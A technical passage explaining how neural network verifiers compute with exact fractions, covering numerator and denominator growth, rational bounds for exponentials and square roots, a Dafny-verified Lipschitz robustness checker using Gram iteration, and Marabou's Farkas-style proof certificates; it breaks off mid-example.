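Outward rounding keeps a bound safe by widening it slightly at almost every step. Calculating with fractions requires no widening, because adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two fractions gives another fraction, which a computer can store exactly if it has enough memory. However, the fractions get longer as the calculation continues, and some functions turn a fraction into a number that can't be written as one.

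### Storing and combining fractions

A program stores a fraction as two integers, a numerator and a denominator, each with as many digits as it needs. GMP, a library for integers of unlimited length, keeps every fraction in a standard form. The denominator is positive, the two integers have no common factor, and zero is 0/1 (GMP, *Rational Internals*). So 6/(−8) becomes −3/4, and two fractions are equal only if their numerators and denominators match.

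To remove common factors, the program divides both integers by their greatest common divisor. GMP's *Binary GCD* describes the method GMP uses for fairly short numbers. It starts with two odd numbers, replaces the larger with their difference, halves that difference until it is odd, and repeats until the two numbers are equal. For 21 and 15, the difference is 6, which halves to 3. For 15 and 3, the difference is 12, which also halves to 3. The greatest common divisor is therefore 3, and 15/21 reduces to 5/7. The method takes about four times as long when the numbers are twice as long. GMP removes common factors after every operation because a few small reductions take less time than one large reduction at the end.

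The rules for calculating with fractions are the familiar ones:

p/q + r/s = (ps + rq)/(qs),  p/q − r/s = (ps − rq)/(qs),
p/q · r/s = (pr)/(qs),  (p/q)/(r/s) = (ps)/(qr) if r ≠ 0.

Adding, subtracting and multiplying fractions requires only additions, subtractions and multiplications of integers, which are exact when the integers can be as long as necessary. If denominators are kept positive, comparison is also exact, because p/q < r/s if and only if ps < rq, and ReLU depends only on the sign of the numerator. When a ReLU network's weights, biases and inputs are fractions, its outputs are therefore fractions too, and a program can compute them exactly.

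The same applies to intervals with fractional endpoints. *Optimization and Code Verification for Embedded Systems Based on Intelligent Controllers* (Bachiri, 2025) gives the example [1/3, 1/2] + [1/6, 1/4] = [1/2, 3/4]. Three times a third was [0.999, 1.01] in three-digit decimals with outward rounding, but it is [1, 1] in fractions.

Exact endpoints do not help with the dependency problem. *Verified Real Number Calculations* (Daumas, Lester and Muñoz, 2007) presents a library of intervals with fractional endpoints for PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs. For x in [0, 1], the true range of x(1 − x) is [0, 1/4], but the interval rules still give [0, 1]. Cutting [0, 1] into 16 equal pieces narrows this to [0, 9/32]. The calculation involves no rounding, so the remaining excess of 1/32 comes entirely from the dependency problem.

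The effect is much stronger when a program subtracts two nearly equal functions. Aviation software often needs the arctangent, which it may approximate by a polynomial. Daumas and colleagues bounded the error of one such polynomial for x in [−1/30, 1/30]. Both functions are close to x there, so their difference behaves like x − x. They had to split the interval into 18 pieces to prove that the error is at most 2⁻⁸, and they estimated that a bound of 2⁻²⁰ would take at least 2²⁰/15, or about 70,000 pieces. They reduced this to 13 by using the error's value at the midpoint and the range of its slope, which is almost zero. Including the second derivative reduced it to five.

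The polynomial's coefficients were binary32 numbers, and Daumas and colleagues entered them as the exact fractions that the format stores. For example, they used 11184811/2²⁵ in place of 1/3. The two differ by about one hundred-millionth, but a difference this small can change the answer to a question about a network.

### Three weights, three exact answers

Take a neuron without an activation function,

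y = 0.1a + 0.2b − 0.3c,

and set a = b = c = 1. If the weights are the decimal fractions 1/10, 2/10 and 3/10, then y is 0.

None of these weights is a binary64 number. The nearest binary64 numbers are 3602879701896397/2⁵⁵ for 0.1, exactly twice that for 0.2, and 5404319552844595/2⁵⁴ for 0.3. With the common denominator 2⁵⁵, the numerator of y is

3602879701896397 + 7205759403792794 − 10808639105689190 = 1.

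So with the stored weights, y is exactly 2⁻⁵⁵, or about 2.8·10⁻¹⁷.

Evaluating the neuron from left to right in binary64 gives twice the exact value. The sum of the first two terms has the numerator 10808639105689191, which needs 54 significant bits, one more than binary64 allows. The sum lies halfway between two binary64 numbers, and the tie rule rounds it up to the one whose numerator ends in 192. Subtracting the third term leaves 2/2⁵⁵ = 2⁻⁵⁴.

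With outward rounding, the lower endpoint of the first sum rounds down to the number ending in 190 and the upper endpoint rounds up to the one ending in 192. Subtracting the third term then gives [0, 2⁻⁵⁴], with the exact value 2⁻⁵⁵ in the middle. This interval also contains the decimal answer, 0, but only by chance, because the calculation started from the stored weights. To guarantee a bound for the decimal weights, the program must first enclose each of them between two neighbouring binary64 numbers. The resulting interval is [−2⁻⁵³, 2⁻⁵⁴].

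In binary32 the stored weights are 13421773/2²⁷, 13421773/2²⁶ and 5033165/2²⁴. This time the third weight slightly exceeds the sum of the other two, so y is negative.

| Weights | Exact y | y computed from left to right in that format | Outward-rounded interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal fractions | 0 | – | – |
| As stored in binary32 | −2⁻²⁷ | 0 | [−2⁻²⁵, 0] |
| As stored in binary64 | 2⁻⁵⁵ | 2⁻⁵⁴ | [0, 2⁻⁵⁴] |

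Suppose we want to prove that y ≤ 0 at this input. Exact calculation shows that this is true for the decimal and binary32 weights but false for the binary64 weights. "Exact" describes only the arithmetic, so a claim about an exact result must also specify the weights.

For a network in use, the relevant weights are normally the stored ones, but a verifier that reads weights from a text file can easily get different ones. Seventeen significant digits are enough to recover any binary64 number, and the binary64 number nearest 0.1 is written with seventeen digits as 0.10000000000000001. A program that reads this text as binary64 recovers the stored weight, but one that reads it as an exact fraction gets 10000000000000001/10¹⁷, which is neither the stored weight nor one tenth.

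Even when computed from the stored weights, the exact result is the network's output in real arithmetic, which may differ from the deployed network's output. The bound y ≤ 2⁻⁵⁵ holds in real arithmetic, but a binary64 program that adds the terms from left to right returns 2⁻⁵⁴. Adding the last two terms first would have given 2⁻⁵⁵.

The denominators allowed in a network's weights also affect which functions it can compute. *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth* (Myrisiotis, 2026) studies ReLU networks that compute the largest of n numbers exactly. If the weights can be any fractions, two hidden layers are enough for every n. But if some prime q divides none of the weights' denominators, an earlier theorem by Averkov, Hojny and Merkert shows that K hidden layers are too few whenever n is greater than qᴷ, whatever the biases. The denominators of floating-point weights are powers of two,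 so the theorem applies with q = 3, and no network with such weights and two hidden layers can return the largest of ten numbers for every input. If a network with two hidden layers does compute this maximum, storing it in floating point therefore always changes its function, even if all later arithmetic is exact. For any fixed q and K, the paper also gives a procedure that finds a fractional input on which a network covered by the theorem is wrong.

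### How long the fractions get

Every finite floating-point number is a dyadic fraction, meaning that its denominator is a power of two. Two dyadic fractions are easy to add because the larger of their denominators is a common denominator. To add 3/8 and 5/32, a program rewrites 3/8 as 12/32 by shifting the numerator two binary places, then adds the numerators to get 17/32. *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (2026) notes that each such sum needs only one shift and one integer addition.

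Suppose the values entering a layer are integers over a common denominator 2ᵗ, and the layer's weights are integers over 2ᵘ. Every product and every sum of products is then an integer over 2ᵗ⁺ᵘ. ReLU doesn't change the denominator. Each such layer therefore adds u bits to the denominator, which is 2ᵗ⁺ʲᵘ after j layers.

The numerators grow in a similar way. If those of the values have at most L bits and those of the weights at most P bits, a product has at most L + P bits. Adding n products and a bias can add about log₂(n + 1) more, so the new length is at most

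L + P + log₂(n + 1), with the logarithm rounded up.

For weights with p significant bits, P is p plus the spread of their exponents, because all the weights in the layer share one denominator. If the largest weight is 2¹⁰ times the smallest, its numerator is ten bits longer than it would be with its own denominator.

An ACAS Xu network has seven layers with at most 50 inputs each. With binary32 weights and an exponent spread of ten, each layer adds at most 24 + 10 + 6 = 40 bits to the numerators, so 24-bit inputs give output numerators of at most about 300 bits. In the worst case, a layer contains both the largest and the smallest positive binary32 numbers, and P, the number of bits needed to write its weights as integers over a common denominator, is 277. For binary64, it is 2,098.

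*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) derives the same kind of growth for transformers, the networks behind language models. Each layer increases the length of the numbers by the logarithm of its width, the logarithm of the weights' common denominator and a constant, because it passes on only sums of earlier values multiplied by constants. Attention scores are longer because they are products of two computed values, but the transformers studied in the paper don't pass them to the next layer. If a network did pass on such products, the length could double at every layer, making the numbers about a thousand times as long after ten layers.

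Denominators that are not powers of two can grow much faster. The fractions 1/3, 1/5 and 1/7 add up to 71/105, and nothing cancels. Ten weights with the first ten primes as denominators, from 2 to 29, need the common denominator 6,469,693,230. That number has 33 bits, although none of the ten primes has more than five. The common denominator of K fractions can have as many bits as all K denominators combined. A layer with 10,000 weights whose 53-bit denominators share no factors could therefore add 530,000 bits to the denominator.

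Decimal weights avoid this because their denominators are powers of ten, and they can take fewer bits than the stored weights. Multiplying by 1/10 in each of ten layers gives 1/10¹⁰, whose denominator has 34 bits. Using the binary64 version of 0.1 instead gives a 517-bit numerator over 2⁵⁵⁰.

### The cost in time

A processor multiplies two binary64 numbers in a single instruction, however many layers came before. With fractions, adding two integers takes time proportional to their length, and multiplying them by the ordinary method takes time proportional to the product of their lengths. In a network, one factor is always a weight of at most P bits and the other has roughly jP bits after j layers, so the total multiplication time grows with the square of the depth. Doubling the number of layers makes an exact pass take about four times as long, compared with about twice as long for a binary64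 pass.

A program can reduce dyadic fractions without searching for common factors, because only factors of 2 can cancel, and they appear as zeros at the end of the binary numerator. GMP's general-purpose fractions do not use this shortcut, and according to its manual, their approach is "badly sub-optimal" for simple factorisations. A program can instead use one power of two as the denominator for a whole layer and work only with the numerators.

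A 300-bit numerator fits in five 64-bit words, so exact arithmetic for a small network need not be extremely slow. However, the program also has to manage memory for numbers of changing length, and it cannot use the optimised matrix libraries and graphics processors that make ordinary networks fast.

There are few measured timings. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote a C++ program that checks proofs from the verifier Marabou, replacing floating-point numbers with exact arithmetic. On proofs about ACAS Xu networks, the new version was about 150 times slower, but it finished every example they ran in under 40 minutes. Exact arithmetic caused only part of the slowdown, because the new version also used another programming language and stored its vectors as lists.

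The robustness checker in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) also calculates with fractions. It takes about 8 milliseconds to check one network output, including reading and printing the numbers. Before checking any outputs, it has to compute bounds on how quickly they can change, which took 20 minutes for a network that classifies pictures of clothing and hours for one that classifies CIFAR-10 images. The method is fast enough to be usable, but Tobler and colleagues did not time the same algorithm in floating-point arithmetic, so we can't tell from these times how much the fractions slow it down.

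### Functions with irrational values

The exponential eˣ is irrational for every fraction x except 0, and so are the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and tanh. The outputs of softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, can also be irrational. So can square roots, such as √2, which occur in Euclidean distances and in layers that rescale their inputs to a standard spread.

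For each such function f, a program needs one fraction that is provably at most f(x) and another that is provably at least f(x). Daumas and colleagues define both as formulas with a parameter n. Increasing n never loosens the bounds, and a large enough n brings them as close to f(x) as desired. If f is increasing, the lower bound at a and the upper bound at b enclose all its values on [a, b], so the inclusion property still holds.

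For the exponential function, the bounds come from the series

eˣ = 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24 + …

When x lies between −1 and 0, the terms alternate in sign and shrink, so stopping after an even power gives an upper bound and after an odd power a lower bound. The error is at most the size of the first term left out. At x = −1, the sum up to x⁴ is 3/8 and the sum up to x⁵ is 11/30, so e⁻¹ lies in [11/30, 3/8]. Substituting these bounds into 1/(1 + e⁻¹) gives bounds on the sigmoid of 1, with the larger bound on e⁻¹ giving the smaller bound on the sigmoid.

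| n | Powers of x used for the two bounds | Bounds on e⁻¹ | Bounds on the sigmoid of 1 | Width of the sigmoid bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to 3 and 2 | [1/3, 1/2] | [2/3, 3/4] | 0.083 |
| 1 | up to 5 and 4 | [11/30, 3/8] | [8/11, 30/41] | 0.0044 |
| 2 | up to 7 and 6 | [103/280, 53/144] | [144/197, 280/383] | 0.00011 |

The series works less well for other values of x. At x = −3, the sum up to x³ is −2. This is a valid lower bound on e⁻³, but it is useless for division because the interval from −2 to a positive upper bound contains zero. Daumas and colleagues therefore reduce every case to exponents between −1 and 0, where both bounds are positive. They bound e^(−3/2) by squaring the bounds on e^(−3/4), and eˣ for positive x by taking the reciprocals of the bounds on e⁻ˣ.

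These bounds are also enough to bound softmax. The probability of a class rises with its own score and falls with every other score, so its lower bound comes from the lower endpoint of its own score and the upper endpoints of the others. A verifier that only has to show which class has the highest score can leave out softmax, because softmax does not change the order of the scores.

The library uses Newton's method for square roots. It starts from y = x + 1 and repeatedly replaces y with the average of y and x/y. The new value is never below √x, because its square exceeds x by (y − x/y)²/4, which cannot be negative. Dividing x by this upper bound gives a lower bound. For √2, the upper bounds are 3, 11/6, 193/132 and 72097/50952. The last is about 1.4150, and the matching lower bound is about 1.4134. But the denominators become about twice as long at every step. These four have 1, 3, 8 and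 16 bits, and after ten steps the denominator has about 2,000.

Even arbitrarily tight bounds cannot settle every comparison. For example, they cannot prove that √2 · √2 ≥ 2, because each lower bound on √2 is slightly too small, so the lower bound on the product stays below 2 however large n is. The automatic proof procedure of Daumas and colleagues uses one value of n, by default 3, and stops without a proof if the bounds do not settle the question. The user can then choose a larger n.

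### Rounding long fractions to short ones

A program can limit the length of its fractions by occasionally rounding the endpoints outwards to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the number of binary places it keeps. With k = 10, the point interval [1/3, 1/3] becomes [341/1024, 342/1024]. If the program rounds to three decimal places instead, the last sigmoid interval in the table, [144/197, 280/383], becomes [0.730, 0.732].

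With rational endpoints, a program can control when it rounds an interval and how many digits it keeps, unlike with ordinary floating-point intervals. It can add all 784 products of a neuron exactly and round only the total. If it rounds to 100 binary places after each of five layers, and each layer makes its input intervals eight times as wide, rounding adds less than 10⁻²⁶ to the width of the final interval. The denominators never exceed 2¹⁰⁰ after rounding, however deep the network is.

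Tobler and colleagues use this compromise in a calculation that repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its own transpose. Without rounding, each multiplication would roughly double the length of the fractions, so after each one they rescale the matrix and cut its entries to 16 decimal places. Because they store single fractions instead of intervals, they compute a bound on what they cut off and add it to the final result. With this rounding, the running time grows in proportion to the number of multiplications.

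## A robustness checker that computes in fractions

Tobler and colleagues wrote their robustness checker in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what each part of the program must do, and the verifier tries to prove that the code does it for every input. Dafny's proofs are about real numbers, which its compiler represents as fractions whose numerators and denominators can be any length. The compiled program therefore calculates without rounding, as the proof assumes.

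The checker still has to approximate in two places. It shortens fractions that would become unmanageably long, and it replaces irrational square roots with fractions slightly above them. A proved bound covers the error in both cases.

The checker bounds a network's scores with Lipschitz constants instead of intervals. It computes these constants once for each network, which is slow, and can then check any number of outputs quickly.

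### The Lipschitz test

The checker measures distance by Euclidean length, ‖v‖ = √(v₁² + v₂² + …). For each pair of classes it needs a number L such that the difference between their scores changes by at most L‖u − v‖ when the input moves from v to u. Suppose the winning score leads a rival by m at the input v. At any u within ε of v, the lead is still at least m − Lε, so the rival cannot catch up if

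m > L·ε.

If this holds for every rival, the network is robust at v. The derivation of L follows two inputs, u and v, through the layers:

1. An affine layer with weights M and bias b turns the inputs into Mu + b and Mv + b. The bias cancels in their difference, M(u − v). Its length is at most ‖M‖·‖u − v‖, where ‖M‖, the operator norm, is the largest factor by which M stretches any vector.
2. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so it cannot increase the distance.
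3. After all the hidden layers, the distance has therefore grown at most by the product of their operator norms.
4. The difference between two scores depends on the last hidden layer through d, the difference between the two classes' rows of weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this step multiplies the distance by at most ‖d‖.

So L is the product of the hidden layers' operator norms and ‖d‖.

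For example, take h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) from the small network as the scores of two classes. The vector (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) is always √2 times as long as (x₁, x₂), so the hidden layer's operator norm is √2. The output rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their difference, (1, −1), also has length √2, so L = √2 · √2 = 2. At the input (½, ½) the scores are 1 and 0, so the test requires 1 > 2ε and certifies every distance below ½. No test could certify a larger distance, because the scores are equal at (½, 0), which is ½ away.

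The test uses only the scores, the constants and ε. So Dafny's proof covers every input that could have produced the given scores, and the time a check takes does not depend on the size of the network.

### What the test and an interval bound each lose

IBP does worse on this example. On the box of radius ε around (½, ½), h₁ is at least 1 − 2ε and h₂ is at most 2ε, so the bound on the lead is 1 − 4ε, which is positive only for ε below ¼. The box is larger than the ball of radius ε, but the network is robust on the box too for every ε below ½. IBP certifies only half of that radius because of the dependency problem. The Lipschitz test avoids the problem here because the operator norm bounds the change in all of the layer's outputs together.

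The opposite happens for a network with scores ReLU(x) and 10·ReLU(−x) at the input x = 1. The hidden layer has operator norm √2 and the difference of the output rows, (1, −10), has length √101, so L is about 14.2. The scores are 1 and 0, so the test certifies distances only up to 0.07. IBP bounds the second neuron at 0 for every ε below 1 and so proves robustness for all of them, which is the best possible result.

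The Lipschitz test loses this much because L must bound the slope everywhere. The difference between the scores has slope 10 for negative x but only slope 1 near the input. Multiplying the norms raises the bound further, from 10 to 14.2, because this treats the direction the hidden layer stretches most as the one to which the output is most sensitive.

The shape of the region matters too. With 784 inputs, the smallest box that encloses a Euclidean ball of radius ε has corners 28ε from the centre. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) therefore ran DeepPoly, the linear-bound method behind GPUPoly, on a box that fits inside the ball. For a ball of radius 0.3, this box has a radius of about 0.0107. The table shows the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and each method proved robust, ignoring rounding in the network.

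| Images | Distance | Lipschitz test | DeepPoly on the smaller box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 97.09% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 79.54% | 49.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 41.26% |

Neither method is better on all three. The region size used in the comparison favours DeepPoly, and the choice of networks favours the Lipschitz test because all of them were trained to keep their Lipschitz constants small.

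### Operator norms from above

No simple formula gives the operator norm of a large matrix, so programs approximate it step by step. The usual power method starts from some vector v, repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged, and measures how much M stretches the result. The vector turns towards the direction that M stretches most. But M stretches no vector by more than ‖M‖, so every estimate is at or below ‖M‖, and the resulting L can be too small even in exact arithmetic. If the starting vector is at right angles to the most-stretched direction, the method never finds that direction in exact arithmetic.

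Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration instead, which Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*. It needs the Frobenius norm ‖M‖_F, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and two facts:

‖M‖ ≤ ‖M‖_F  and  ‖M‖² = ‖MᵀM‖.

The method starts from M₀ = M and computes Mₖ₊₁ = MₖᵀMₖ. Each step squares the operator norm, so ‖M‖ is the 2ᵏ-th root of ‖Mₖ‖, and the 2ᵏ-th root of ‖Mₖ‖_F is an upper bound on ‖M‖. The Dafny program takes both facts and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, all textbook results, as axioms.

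The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has an operator norm of 1.618034 to six decimal places. The power method below starts from the vector (1, 0).

| Steps | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000000 | 1.732051 |
| 1 | 1.581139 | 1.626577 |
| 2 | 1.617215 | 1.618126 |
| 3 | 1.618017 | 1.618034 |

The last Gram value exceeds the true norm by about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024) prove in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* that the convergence is quadratic, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step once the bound is close.

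The number of steps a network needs can be estimated from the worst case. The Frobenius norm of a matrix with 128 rows is at most √128, or about 11, times its operator norm. Using Frobenius norms directly could therefore make L more than 200 million times too large for a network with eight such layers. After 11 steps, each layer's excess factor is at most the 2,048th root of √128, or about 1.0012, so the eight layers together make L less than 1% too large.

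### Shortening the fractions

Every entry of MᵀM is a sum of products of two entries of M, so if the entries of M are integers over 2³⁰, those of MᵀM are integers over 2⁶⁰, and the next step gives integers over 2¹²⁰. The numerators grow in the same way. In the example, the largest entry is 2 after the first step, then 5, 34 and 1,597 after the next three. After twelve steps, every entry has a denominator of about 123,000 bits.

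The program prevents this by dividing MᵀM by a number r close to its Frobenius norm and cutting each entry of the result to 16 decimal places. The division does not shorten the fractions, but it keeps the entries at a similar size from step to step, so that 16 places always give similar accuracy. The cut shortens them, and it also changes the matrix. Let T be the matrix after the cut and E what the program cut off. Then

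‖M‖² = ‖MᵀM‖ = r·‖T + E‖ ≤ r·(‖T‖ + ‖E‖),

and so ‖M‖ ≤ √(r·(‖T‖ + ‖E‖)). The program knows E exactly, since it calculates in fractions, and uses its Frobenius norm as an upper bound on ‖E‖. The value of r need not be exact, because the program divides by r and later multiplies by the same r.

Without the correction, the bound can be unsound. Suppose the program keeps only two decimal places and takes one step from the matrix M with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). MᵀM has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and its Frobenius norm is √7, which we round up to r = 2.65. Dividing by r gives entries of 0.3773… and 0.7547…, which the program truncates to 0.37 and 0.75. The Frobenius norm of T is then at most 0.9866, and that of E is at most 0.0136. With the correction, the bound is √(2.65 · 1.0002), or about 1.6281, which is above the true value of about 1.6180. Without it, the bound would be √(2.65 · 0.9866), or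 about 1.6169, which is too low.

With 16 places the correction is tiny, since the Frobenius norm of E is below 10⁻¹³ even for a 784 by 784 matrix. After the last step, the program bounds the final matrix by its Frobenius norm, then applies the formula once for each step, going backwards to the original matrix. Each square root halves any relative excess from the later steps.

### Square roots from above

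A Dafny specification can refer to the exact square root of 7, but a program that computes in fractions cannot return it. Tobler and colleagues therefore prove only that their square-root routine returns a fraction at least as large as the true root, which is all an upper bound on L requires.

The routine computes √x by Heron's method, as Daumas and colleagues do, repeatedly replacing the estimate r with the average of r and x/r. It starts from x if x is at least 1 and from 1 otherwise, so the starting value is never below √x, and neither is any later average. For √7 the values are 7, 4, 2.875, 2.6549 and 2.6458. The program stops when a step lowers the value by no more than 10⁻¹¹, or after two million steps with a warning. If it stops early, the bound is looser but still sound.

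The fixed tolerance of 10⁻¹¹ makes the bound very loose for extremely small numbers. When x is almost 0, each step roughly halves the value, so the routine goes from 1 to ½ to ¼ and stops at 2⁻³⁷, or about 7.3·10⁻¹². Tobler and colleagues tested a network with two weights of about ±10⁻³⁸, for which L should be about 2.4·10⁻³⁸. The checker returned 7.3·10⁻¹², which is sound but too large by a factor of about 10²⁶. Weights this small have little practical use, but they matter as a test because ordinary floating-point code can round their squares to 0.

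### Results on three image datasets

Tobler and colleagues trained one network for each dataset with a method by Leino and colleagues, which rewards robustness as measured by estimated Lipschitz constants. They then compared their checker with Leino and colleagues' floating-point code, which has no proof of correctness.

| | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | 1,024 | 1,664 | 1,536 |
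| Correctly classified | 98.4% | 89.1% | 57.7% |
| Distance | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.141 |
| Certified by the Dafny checker | 95.74% | 83.65% | 46.12% |
| Certified by the unverified code | 95.76% | 83.70% | 46.42% |
| Time to compute the norms | 17 minutes | 20 minutes | 19 hours |

On MNIST, the difference of 0.02 percentage points amounts to two of the 10,000 test images. The researchers also attacked the MNIST network with several methods for finding adversarial examples. The attacks failed on about 97.5% of the images, so the checker missed at most 1.7% of the robust images. More Gram steps would not help, because the certified share stopped rising after 11 steps.

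Once the norms were computed, each check took about 8 milliseconds. Preparing the CIFAR-10 network took so much longer mainly because it has 3,072 inputs instead of 784. For the first layer, MᵀM has one row and one column per input, and multiplying two such matrices takes time proportional to the cube of their size. With 3.9 times as many inputs, the multiplication should therefore take about 60 times as long, which is close to the measured ratio of 67.

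The low accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from the network rather than the use of fractions. Tobler and colleagues cite unverified results in which more advanced architectures classified 78.1% of the images correctly and robustly at the same distance, compared with 35.95% for their network. Their checker cannot handle those architectures yet because it accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. Adding biases should be straightforward, since they cancel in the derivation of L.

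The proof also assumes that the scores are exact outputs of the real-arithmetic network, but the experiments used scores from a network running in floating point. Murray's 2026 paper bounds the difference between the exact and floating-point scores.

### Faults in the unverified code

While developing their checker, Tobler and colleagues found three ways in which the code of Leino and colleagues could certify outputs that were not robust:

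- A safeguard against division by zero made the estimated Lipschitz constants too small for some networks with small weights.
- The test treated equal scores wrongly. If all the scores were equal, it certified the output at every distance, although the slightest change can alter the class.
- For extremely small weights, floating-point rounding turned the Lipschitz constants into 0, so the test again certified everything.

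These faults hardly affect networks trained in the ordinary way, as the close agreement in the table suggests, but someone who supplies a network or an input could exploit them. On a deliberately altered digit classifier, the code certified 98.42% of the test images as correctly classified and robust at a distance of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of those images.

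Only the last of the three faults comes from rounding. The other two are programming errors, which replacing floating-point numbers with fractions would not have fixed. The Dafny proof rules them out because it covers the code itself. The proof also required a different algorithm, because the power method cannot be proved to return an upper bound.

### Gram iteration in binary64

Tobler and colleagues suggested that compiling Dafny's real numbers to interval arithmetic might save time. Murray instead ran Gram iteration in binary64 floating point and added a bound on its rounding errors, while the rest of Murray's checker still calculates in fractions.

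The bound comes from a standard result about sums of products. With u = 2⁻⁵³, the computed sum of n products differs from the exact sum by at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of their absolute values, plus a tiny allowance for products too small to be stored at full precision. For n = 512, the factor is about 6·10⁻¹⁴. The result holds for any order of addition, so a program can use an optimised matrix library for the multiplication. It then uses the error bound for each step in the same way as the Dafny program uses ‖E‖.

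Frobenius norms need a correction too. Murray adds up the N squared entries of a matrix in binary64 to get a sum σ, and bounds the exact sum by

(σ + a)/(1 − γ),  with γ = Nu/(1 − Nu),

where a is the allowance for very small products. A square-root routine that never returns too low a value finishes the calculation. For a matrix of 512 by 512 entries, γ is about 3·10⁻¹¹. The formula for γ is slightly larger than (1 + u)ᴺ − 1, but as an exact fraction the latter would have a denominator of about 14 million bits. The program also checks that every result is finite and refuses to certify the network if one is not.

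| Network | Norms in fractions (Tobler and colleagues) | Norms in binary64 (Murray) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17 minutes | 5.5 seconds |
| Fashion MNIST | 20 minutes | 10.3 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 19 hours | 19.5 seconds |

The CIFAR-10 calculation was about 3,500 times faster. With the binary64 norms, Murray obtained the same percentages of robust and correctly classified images in real arithmetic as the Dafny checker, to two decimal places, on all three datasets. Tracking the errors therefore had almost no effect on these percentages in practice.

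Binary64 accounts for only part of the speed-up. Murray used a newer laptop and chose the smaller of MᵀM and MMᵀ, which have the same operator norm. The first CIFAR-10 layer has 512 neurons, so MMᵀ has 512 rows instead of 3,072, and squaring it takes 1/216 as many multiplications with ordinary matrix multiplication. The Dafny program could use the same shortcut with fractions. However, Murray's times include computing a second norm for every layer, which the floating-point bounds require.

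Murray's program also has a weaker guarantee than the Dafny checker. A proof assistant has checked the theorems behind it, including those on Gram iteration, but not the Python code that applies them. Murray tested the code by comparing its real-arithmetic results with those of the Dafny checker on the three image networks.

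## Bounds checked in a theorem prover: Marabou certificates and TorchLean

The Dafny checker is small enough for its programmers to prove all of its code correct. Marabou is a large, heavily optimised library, and Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, consider a direct proof of its correctness close to infeasible. Marabou can instead search for an answer and pass it to a much simpler program that checks it. Marabou itself then needs no proof, because if it makes a mistake, the check fails and the user gets no result rather than a false one.

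A violating input is easy to check by running the network on it. If the verifier reports that no such input exists, it has to supply a proof certificate, which is data that a separate checker can use to confirm the result. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added certificates to Marabou. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. Desmartin and colleagues wrote another checker in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so the program they proved correct is also the one that runs.

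### A certificate for linear constraints

Marabou looks for a violation of the property. It turns the network and the negated property into a query consisting of equations, the ReLUs, and a lower and an upper bound for every variable, including the inputs, neurons and outputs. If no values satisfy the query, the property holds.

A query might consist of the single equation x₁ + x₂ − h = 0, with x₁ and x₂ in [0, 1] and h at least 5/2. By the interval rules, the left side is at most 1 + 1 − 5/2 = −½, so it cannot equal 0 and the query has no solution.

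With several equations, each may be possible on its own although all of them together are not. The certificate is then a list of multipliers, one for each equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier, adds the results and collects the terms, which gives one equation of the form

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ = 0.

It then computes the largest value the left side can take within the bounds, using the upper bound of xⱼ where cⱼ is positive and the lower bound where cⱼ is negative. If this value is below 0, the query has no solution. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) also describes the certificate as a linear equation that the variable bounds violate.

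After the terms are collected, each variable occurs only once, so the dependency problem does not arise. Farkas's lemma, in the form that Marabou uses, states that either the equations and bounds have a solution or some list of multipliers makes the largest value negative, but not both. So when linear constraints have no solution, one interval evaluation with the right multipliers is enough to prove it. Marabou already runs the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, and gets the multipliers from it.

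The checker does not need to know where the multipliers came from. As with the multipliers in PyRAT, a bad choice gives a looser bound but never an unsound one. We can see this by adding the bounds to the equation in the example:

(x₁ + x₂ − h) + (1 − x₁) + (1 − x₂) + (h − 5/2) = −½.

At a solution, the first bracket would be 0 and the other three would be at least 0, so their sum could not be −½. Desmartin and colleagues proved this half of the lemma in Imandra, with a proof of nearly 200 lines. The other half is that suitable multipliers exist whenever there is no solution. Soundness does not depend on it, because if Marabou fails to find the multipliers, the checker has no certificate to accept.

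### A tree of certificates

ReLUs are not linear, so Marabou splits them into cases. For each h = ReLU(z) it adds a variable a = h − z, which is never negative. Either the neuron is inactive, with z ≤ 0 and h = 0, or it is active, with z ≥ 0 and a = 0. Each case changes only the bounds, not the equations.

The small network with y = h₁ − h₂ needs one split. In Marabou's form, its equations are

1. x₁ + x₂ − z₁ = 0
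2. x₁ − x₂ − z₂ = 0
3. h₁ − z₁ − a₁ = 0
4. h₂ − z₂ − a₂ = 0
5. h₁ − h₂ − y = 0

To prove that y > −¼, we add the bound y ≤ −¼ and show that the resulting query has no solution. The linear constraints alone have a solution, with h₂ = a₂ = 1, y = −1 and every other variable at 0, so no certificate exists before the split. This solution violates only the constraint h₂ = ReLU(z₂).

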